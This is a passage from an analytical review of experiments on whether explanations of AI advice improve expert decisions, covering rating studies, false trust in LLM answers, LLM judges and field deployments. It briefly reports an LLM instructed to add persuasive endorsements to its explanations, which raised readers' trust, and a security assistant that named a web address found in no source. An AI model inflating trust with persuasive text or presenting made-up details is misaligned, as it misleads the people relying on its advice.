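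In the test that followed, people who had been given no explanations were off by an average of 2.87 years, those given empty ones by 3.05 and those given actionable ones by 2.52. Actionable explanations were significantly better than empty ones, but significantly better than none only on a second measure, the bonus people earned for accurate answers. Again, no rating differed significantly between the groups.

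Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people are equally satisfied with empty and actionable explanations. The evidence supports this well for satisfaction with the AI, which the two groups rated nearly identically. It is less clear for ratings of how much the explanations helped. The group with actionable explanations rated their help 0.30 standard deviations higher, a difference that a study with 63 people per group will miss more often than not. The groups' test errors differed by about 0.6 standard deviations. The ratings may therefore have favored the better explanations, but too weakly for the study to detect.

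Each person also saw only one kind of explanation. The three fraud analysts saw both real and placebo explanations and did rate the placebos lower, so a paired study with professionals may be better at detecting uninformative explanations.

Two of the ratings did correlate with individual performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations had helped more (r = −0.32). But people saw their errors after each test answer, so they knew how well they had done when they filled in the questionnaire, and someone who has just done well is likely to think the practice was good. These correlations also don't help a developer choose a format, because they compare people rather than explanations.

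### Feeling that one understands a chart

Written explanations can raise ratings even when we don't know whether people learned anything from them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP charts and heat maps. Everyone rated each chart once on its own and once with a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in counterbalanced order. With the text, people's agreement that they understood how the model being explained worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

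The people whose sense of understanding rose also tended to trust the prediction more, and this accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people understand the charts, or that logical-sounding prose may have given them an illusion of understanding. These explanations can't be separated here, because the study included no comprehension questions and gave people no advice to accept or reject. Even one question per chart, such as which feature had raised the score most, would have helped.

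The language model was instructed to support the idea of people and AI working together and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The published example, about a heat map of a circuit board, ends with the good results from the Siemens factory experiment, and perceived understanding rose most for this chart. Participants were therefore reading an endorsement along with an explanation, and the endorsement could raise trust by itself. The example is nearly 200 words long, but across all the charts people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that was not significant, so many of them may have skimmed the text.

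### False trust in language-model explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) checked whether people were right to believe an AI. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

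Each of the five versions in the table had 25 participants. "Reasoning" is the text the model produced while working towards its answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Answer and reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
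| Answer and summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that the reasoning and the one-sided arguments significantly increased it, but their figures don't support this. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with a one-sided argument, 41.9% with the reasoning and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones.

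The one-sided argument fits the paper's warning better, since people who saw it accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance. Showing both sides is a promising idea, but its advantage is uncertain for the same reason.

The helpfulness ratings, which measured whether participants felt the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, are more informative. People rated the one-sided arguments most helpful and the reasoning least helpful, but they judged slightly more answers correctly with the reasoning. When people who saw the reasoning called it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. A rating of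 "helpful" was thus a better sign that someone had accepted the answer than that they had judged it correctly. Finding the explanation helpful may have led people to accept the answer, but they rated it after judging the answer, so they may also have found it helpful because they had already decided to agree.

### How acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose an AI advises investigators on 100 alerts and gives correct advice on 80 of them. With the old format, the investigators accept 90% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. A new, more persuasive format raises these figures to 94% and 55%. The investigators can only escalate or clear an alert, so rejecting the advice is correct exactly when the advice is wrong.

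| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 72 | 75.2 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 6 | 11 |
| All advice accepted, of 100 | 78 | 86.2 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 86 | 84.2 |

Acceptance rises from 78% to 86%, while accuracy falls from 86% to 84%. The investigators' ratings would probably rise with acceptance. Feedzai's fraud analysts, for example, became more confident with explanations that did not improve their decisions. The 22 doctors in the lung study gave their highest trust ratings to a format that did not make them more accurate.

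The result depends on how often the AI is right. The new format raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI's advice is right and lowers it by 25 points when the advice is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than 86% of the time. If the AI were right on 90% of alerts, accuracy would rise from 88% to 89%. A format that lowers accuracy with one model could therefore raise it after an upgrade.

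The effect on accuracy also depends on what people do after they reject advice. When a diagnosis has many possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion may choose another wrong answer. If such doctors find the right answer only half the time, accuracy in the original example is 79% with the old format and 79.7% with the new one. Accepting more wrong advice does less harm in this case because the doctors would often have been wrong anyway.

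### AI models as stand-in judges

Experts are scarce, so some researchers use language models instead. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, GPT-4o from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, turn SHAP values into short narratives explaining forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The same models also judged the forecasts with the help of these narratives. In an earlier study, AI graders gave narratives by the two models 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

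The judges made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. In the comparisons below, they had the same data and SHAP values with and without the narrative.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a forecast's error after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
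| Recognize a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was significant. The narratives described the corrupted data as if it made sense, and the judges became even more inclined to call every forecast reliable. The other differences could be due to chance, but the study doesn't rule out a benefit. For the task with five examples, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.75 to 4.61, which includes a large improvement.

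In the remaining experiment, some judges got a narrative about a different week. They were correct 45.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for judges with the matching narrative and 45.0% for those with none. Confidence was higher with either narrative than without one, although the increase for the mismatched narrative fell just short of significance (p = .051). These results fit Lukassen and colleagues' inference that the mere presence of text makes judges more confident, but the increases were only 0.09 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

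Models used as judges can begin each case with no memory of the last one, so studies don't need to counterbalance for learning or fatigue. They can also try hundreds of versions of an explanation cheaply. This makes them useful for finding failures, such as a narrative that makes corrupted data look normal, before experts review the explanations.

But a model is a poor substitute for someone who struggles with charts. These judges could read the SHAP values directly as text, so a narrative that repeated the values added little. A doctor who doesn't know what a SHAP value is might learn much more from the same narrative. The doctor might also be more easily misled by it, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect, but judgments by models can't settle this. They also can't show whether professionals would read the text on a busy day, find it tiring, or know something from their own work that contradicts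 it. All 2,730 judgments come from only two models, and newer ones may be better at noticing implausible data.

### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Researchers must first define the decision by listing the possible actions, the possible facts the person doesn't know, how likely each fact is, and a score for each combination of action and fact. For an investigator reviewing an alert, the actions are to escalate or clear it, and the unknown fact is whether the flagged activity is money laundering.

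Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are laundering. Escalating one of these earns 5 points, escalating an innocent customer costs 1 point, and clearing an alert earns nothing. Guo and colleagues then distinguish three values:

- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from looking at the individual cases. Without looking, the best policy is to escalate everything, which earns 20 × 5 − 80 = 20 points. If an ideal decision-maker who used all the information in the files would earn 70, the theoretic value is 50.
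- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. If the best possible use of the investigators' current decisions would earn 60 points, 10 are left for an explanation to add.
- The behavioral value is what an experiment finds when some people get the explanation and others don't. If the investigators' score rises from 60 to 63, the behavioral value is 3 points, or 30% of what was available.

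Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation a program computes from the case data and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker, because it contains nothing about the case that isn't already in the data. Such explanations can therefore help real people only by drawing their attention to things they would otherwise miss.

This approach makes null results easier to interpret. In the lung study, for example, a few doctors' answers would have been enough to calculate that an explanation could add almost nothing. With this calculation, developers would also avoid testing explanations on a decision where the individual details hardly matter.

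The calculation is harder to apply where experts disagree about the right answer or about how serious different mistakes are. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating it with a range of scores when the seriousness of mistakes is unclear. Experts may also know things that are not in the data. A doctor who has seen the patient can do better than the ideal decision-maker who has only the file, so a limit calculated from the file would be too low.

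### What ratings capture and accuracy does not

Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* makes the same proposal, and some readers objected. One argued that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use an accurate AI that can't be questioned. An explanation could then be worthwhile because it leads people to use the tool, even if they make slightly worse decisions with the explanation than with the AI's answer alone.

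In the example with 100 alerts, suppose investigators without AI are right 76% of the time. If they consult the tool on half of the alerts with the old format, their overall accuracy is (86 + 76) / 2 = 81%. If they like the new format enough to consult it on 90% of the alerts, their overall accuracy is about 83%, even though they are less accurate when using the new format than when using the old one.

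This argument holds only if ratings predict use. Davis found that ratings of usefulness predicted use of office software, but people's stated attitudes can also differ from their behavior. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written answers to scholarly questions. The PaperTrail display marked claims in an answer that the source papers did not support and claims from the papers that the answer had left out. The researchers reported less trust in the AI with this display than with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort that more careful editing would have required.

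Ratings are most useful for measuring a person's own experience. If an investigator finds a format exhausting, that is a drawback even if every decision is correct, and asking is the most direct way to find out. When two formats lead to equal accuracy, it makes sense to choose the one that people find easier and more comfortable. Researchers should ask for ratings after people have done the actual task, because preferences can change with the task, as they did in the meals experiment.

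Another reader of Hullman's post pointed out that an explanation can give people a good reason to reject an experiment's scoring. Suppose an AI recommends against a loan because the applicant faces discrimination at work and could lose their job. A loan officer might approve the loan on principle, and an experiment that scored only repayment would count this as a worse decision.

### Pooled evidence

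Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, could show whether the small experiments above are typical. Guo and colleagues cite one on AI-assisted decisions that, by their count, covers 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Truss and colleagues cite a different meta-analysis, which found that explanations significantly improved performance. The two findings may not conflict. If the second meta-analysis compared explained advice with no AI at all, the gain could come mostly from the advice.

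Both results concern performance, but not whether ratings predict it. To pool evidence on that question, researchers would need studies that measured both ratings and accuracy for the same pair of formats, with separate results for right and wrong advice. They could then check whether larger differences in ratings go with larger differences in accuracy. Among the experiments described earlier, ratings and accuracy went together in Rajhans's study of security alerts but not in the study of factory workers.

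## What deployed systems show that simulated reviews cannot

Most research on AI advice uses prepared cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Of these, 206 took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios, and 68 took place in real work. The median trial had 28 decisions per person, which some investigators would make in a day.

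### What prepared cases leave out

An expert with two cases and half an hour can read a long written account closely, but the same expert may read only the first line when there are 60 alerts to close by evening. If each account takes 40 seconds longer to read than a chart, reading them all adds 40 minutes. Clinicians also face interruptions and incomplete information, so *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on diagnostic AI, warns that tests outside the clinic can make a system look more reliable than it is.

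At work, experts have other sources of information, such as the customer's history or a colleague who knows the customer. In a simulated review, the explanation may be the only source of this context, so it can seem more useful than it would be at work.

Accountability could make an explanation format more or less useful. Investigators who may have to defend a decision to a regulator might check every explanation carefully, or they might escalate anything doubtful regardless of the explanation. They might also like a written account simply because they can paste it into their report.

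Finally, people change as they use a tool for months. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the immediate effect of an algorithm's help, when people first receive it, from the habituation effect, which is how much the benefit changes with repeated use. The same applies to explanations. If a written account raises accuracy by 5 points at first, but by only 1 point after three months, when investigators skim it, the immediate effect is 5 points and the habituation effect is −4. A single session with a panel can measure only the immediate effect. A third effect, the skilling effect, is how people who lose the tool compare with people who never had it. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined any change of this kind.

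Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The clinicians thought explanations matter most for establishing trust in a new tool and less as people get to know it. This is plausible, but none of the 14 had used an AI-driven tool of this kind, so they were predicting.

### One real alert in a hundred

Prepared cases often include a much higher share of real problems than a working queue does. In an invented example, investigators escalate 80% of real alerts and 10% of false ones when given a chart, and 95% and 20% when given a written account. The table applies these rates to a panel's 100 prepared alerts, 80 of them real, and to a queue of 1,000 alerts, 10 of them real.

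| | Panel: chart | Panel: written account | Queue: chart | Queue: written account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 8 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 |
| False alerts escalated | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 99 of 990 | 198 of 990 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 92% | 90% | 80% |
| Share of escalated alerts that are real | 97% | 95% | 7% | 5% |

The written account scores 10 points higher on the panel and about 10 points lower in the queue, even though investigators respond to each kind of alert the same way in both. For every 1,000 alerts in the queue, investigators who use it catch 1.5 more launderers and send 99 more innocent customers to a senior colleague. At ten minutes per escalation, the extra false alarms take 16.5 hours. A bank might still choose the written account, because missing a launderer can cost much more than a false alarm.

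The calculation assumes people behave the same way in both settings, and they probably don't. After fifty false alarms in a row, an investigator expects the next alert to be false too and may clear it without reading the explanation. Even in the more realistic experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, 15% of payments were fraudulent.

A fully realistic mix of real and false alerts is hard to use with a small panel. If each expert reviews 20 alerts and one alert in a hundred is real, only 18% of the experts will see a real alert.

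### A nurse-scheduling system in service

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 nurses in eight departments of a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Managers planned shifts by hand from January to June 2023 and with an AI system from July to December. The system predicts how much work each nurse can take on, and an optimizer then assigns the shifts. Nurses could open SHAP explanations based on the prediction model.

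| | By hand | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling time (hours per month) | 32.0 | 6.0 |
| Error rate | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Shift preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Nurses' satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Managers' satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.7 |

These are large improvements, but explanations probably had little to do with most of them. The optimizer produces a monthly schedule in about 13 minutes and can't produce one that breaks the rules on rest or staffing. It would save time and prevent those errors even if nobody looked at the SHAP charts. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital in the second half of the year could have contributed, as Shia and colleagues acknowledge.

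They nevertheless attribute the fall in errors mainly to people using SHAP to check schedules, and argue that staff would probably not have kept using a system without explanations. The hospital never tried the optimizer without SHAP, so the study can't test either claim. The usage figures also cast some doubt on the second claim. By the third month, 148 nurses had adopted the system but only 82 regularly viewed the explanations, so at least 66 used it without viewing them regularly.

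Nurses who viewed explanations more often were more satisfied (r = 0.456). Explanations may have made them more satisfied, or satisfied nurses may have been more willing to explore the system. Nurses who are comfortable with software might also be both more satisfied and more likely to view explanations. In a survey, 122 nurses said that SHAP explanations had helped them understand their shifts, but at least 40 of them did not view explanations regularly. These nurses may have learned enough from an occasional look, or may simply have approved of the idea of explanations. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the charts.

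The hospital could have separated the two effects by giving all eight departments the optimizer but showing SHAP explanations in only four, chosen at random. Shia and colleagues also call for randomized trials of scheduling with and without explanations.

The deployment did reveal things that a panel could not. Scheduling took 8.2 hours in the first month before settling at 6.0, and the error rate fell from 7.8% to 4.8% over the same period, so a one-day trial would have underestimated the system. Managers also used the explanations to resolve disputes. One said, "When someone questions an assignment, I can show them the SHAP explanation." Panel members have no shifts of their own to dispute, so they might rate the same chart for clarity without anyone discovering this use.

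### An assistant in a security operations center

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 months of fieldwork in the security operations center of a large university. Two doctoral students worked shifts as analysts and built an assistant that uses a language model to collect evidence about an alert and draft the analyst's report. In the last four months, experienced analysts could use it whenever they wanted. The researchers examined 108 alerts that six analysts had handled with it. Three of the six handled 100 of these alerts.

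Analysts used the assistant for only 1.4% of alerts in the first four weeks. It presented its findings as text, and although the text was correct, analysts would not rely on it. One analyst repeated every search by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each web page it had consulted. Use rose to 47.9% of alerts over the last four weeks, and analysts included at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports after the change.

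The screenshots were a change of format, because they mostly repeated what the text already contained. Banstola and colleagues think the screenshots worked because analysts could check them at a glance, and because a model that produces only text could not have made them up. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations help when experts can check them. A more practical reason is that analysts always put screenshots in their reports, so the assistant was doing that chore for them. The researchers also changed the report layout later, and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the assistant. The study had only three alerts from before the screenshots, too few to separate these influences.

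Technology acceptance studies use ratings to predict use, while this study recorded use directly. But analysts sometimes used the assistant's work without agreeing with it. They kept all or part of the draft text for 98 of the 108 alerts, but agreed with the assistant's verdict on only 72 and deleted its recommended action from 34.

Many of the disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 had the same cause, a type of internet connection that looks suspicious in general but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common it was, but the assistant had no tool for finding out, and a panel of outside experts might not have known either.

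The assistant once named a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is only one case. No independent expert reviewed the 108 alerts, so the study can't show whether the assistant made analysts more or less accurate.

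The evidence on speed is also uncertain. One of the three main users took a median of 9.9 minutes per alert with the assistant, and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, against an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, against an estimate of 8 for routine alerts and 20 to 30 for complex ones. Banstola and colleagues conclude that the assistant saved 30% to 50% of the time. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was. But the estimates for manual work came from memory, and analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant, perhaps picking easy ones. The assistant probably saved some time, but the true saving could be quite different from 30% to 50%.

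### A live experiment in which only SHAP varied

Neither deployment shows what the explanations contributed. An earlier experiment at a European public employment service comes much closer, because the researchers randomized only the explanation (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*).

When someone registers as unemployed, a counselor at this service rates that person's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counselors at six job centers saw a model's rating and risk score before giving their own rating. At three centers chosen at random, 79 counselors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important, while the 77 counselors at the other three centers did not. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

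Wan and colleagues analyzed 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. Counselors' final ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate with SHAP, and about 14 points less accurate when SHAP listed a college education as a reason for the high rating. The model associated a degree with higher risk, but counselors without SHAP tended to lower the rating for graduates, which suggests that they believed the opposite. The researchers argue that the explanation drew counselors' attention to this disagreement and away from other relevant information. When counselors kept the high rating despite the disagreement, they were about 0.17 points more confident on a five-point scale than counselors without SHAP.

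Few simulated reviews could have produced this result, because it depended on beliefs that counselors brought from their own work and on outcomes that took a year to appear. Because of this delay, counselors also got no feedback during the experiment and could not learn when to trust the explanations.

The main weakness is that the researchers randomized six centers rather than 5,728 people. The 14-point drop is highly significant in their regression, but there are only 20 ways to choose three centers out of six, so a test based on that random choice can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/20, or .10, however large the difference. Other differences between the centers, such as how the pandemic affected local jobs, could explain part of the result. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) write that technical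 limitations prevented them from randomizing individual counselors, but that counselors at the different centers were comparable. The experiment is a serious warning that SHAP can make professionals' decisions worse, but it needs to be repeated with more centers.

Later studies have parts of this design:

- Alibaba randomized live work on a much larger scale in August 2024. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats, but it tested the AI as a whole.
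- *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports a live experiment in 2023 that varied the explanations in emails recommending jobs. The recipients were job seekers, not professionals.
- *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system that has given a hospital's doctors live advice on insulin doses since December 2022. To measure whether explanations helped, however, the researchers went back to prepared cases, with eight clinicians and 40 patient records.

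The factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues also varied only the explanation, but it used prepared pictures, and at most 56 workers were available in one shift.

Explanations may not help even when professionals judge real material. iStart's trade report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a narrative explanation made them follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions further.

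### From silent trials to a staged rollout

*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a 2026 review, recommends several steps for moving medical AI from prepared cases to routine use. A silent study comes first, followed by a live comparison of clinicians with and without the AI, and then continued monitoring.

In a silent trial, the AI processes new cases as they arrive, but the professionals don't see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that such a trial can measure accuracy on real cases but can't show whether the AI saves time. It also can't show whether an explanation helps, because nobody reads it. It can, however, give researchers a realistic mix of cases to show a panel, including wrong advice and the explanations that would have come with it. Standards for silent trials are still undeveloped, and in February 2026 Adelaide University's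 *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported that a global review had found huge variation in how researchers run them.

Researchers can report the first live tests using DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical evaluation. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, covers the intended users, how the AI fits into patients' care, safety and human factors. CONSORT-AI, a separate guideline for reports of full trials, covers how people interact with the AI, what skills they need and what errors occur, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

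A trial could meet all these requirements and still test only the system as a whole. To isolate the explanation's effect, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation, and recording when clinicians overrule the AI.

A staged rollout is a practical way to make this comparison. Suppose a bank has eight teams that all use the same model and see its reasons as a chart. Each month, two more teams, chosen at random, switch to the written account. Until the last teams switch, the bank can compare teams that have switched with teams that have not. A new regulation or a busy holiday season would affect both groups, so the bank would be less likely to mistake its effect for the effect of the new format. The nurse-scheduling study had no such protection against outside events.

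Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. A trial of explanations with this design would show whether their benefit fades with use and what happens when people lose them. Only two of the 274 trials in their review used any kind of stepped rollout.

The main obstacle is the number of alerts required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed launderers from 20% to 10%, the bank needs about 200 alerts that involve actual laundering for each format. If one alert in a hundred does, that means 20,000 alerts per format, and more once the bank allows for similarities within teams. The bank also has to find the launderers its investigators missed, for instance by having a second team review a random sample of cleared alerts. A smaller organization could use a staged rollout to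 measure the time per alert or the number of escalations, because these measures require far fewer cases.

### Which design supports which claim

Each claim in this table needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Experts preferred this format on these cases | Ratings of each format, with the order counterbalanced |
| Experts decided differently with it | Recorded decisions with each format |
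| Experts decided better with it | Known answers, and wrong advice among the cases |
| Experts would decide better on a typical day's cases | A realistic mix of cases, for example from a silent trial |
| Experts use it in their work | Logs from a live deployment, including which explanations people open and when they overrule the AI |
| This format reduces errors in service | A randomized or staged rollout in which only the format differs, with independent checks of the outcomes |

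The crypto study claimed operational utility based on ratings from prepared cases, but that claim requires evidence from real work. The nurse-scheduling and security studies have evidence of use, but neither shows that explanations reduced errors. The employment service experiment has nearly the right design to test whether explanations reduce errors, but it included too few centers to support a firm conclusion.

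Simulated reviews have some advantages over live evidence. In a simulated review, researchers know the right answers and can give every expert the same cases. They can also include dangerous advice without harming anyone, as the CORONET researchers did. Banstola and colleagues found controlled experiments infeasible in the security operations center because they wanted to disrupt the analysts as little as possible.

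Simulation is also a cheap way to reject bad formats. If experts misread a chart when they have plenty of time, they will probably misread it when they are busy. A format that works well with ten prepared cases, however, may be too slow for a queue of a thousand. Developers can therefore use panels to narrow the options to one or two formats before an expensive rollout.
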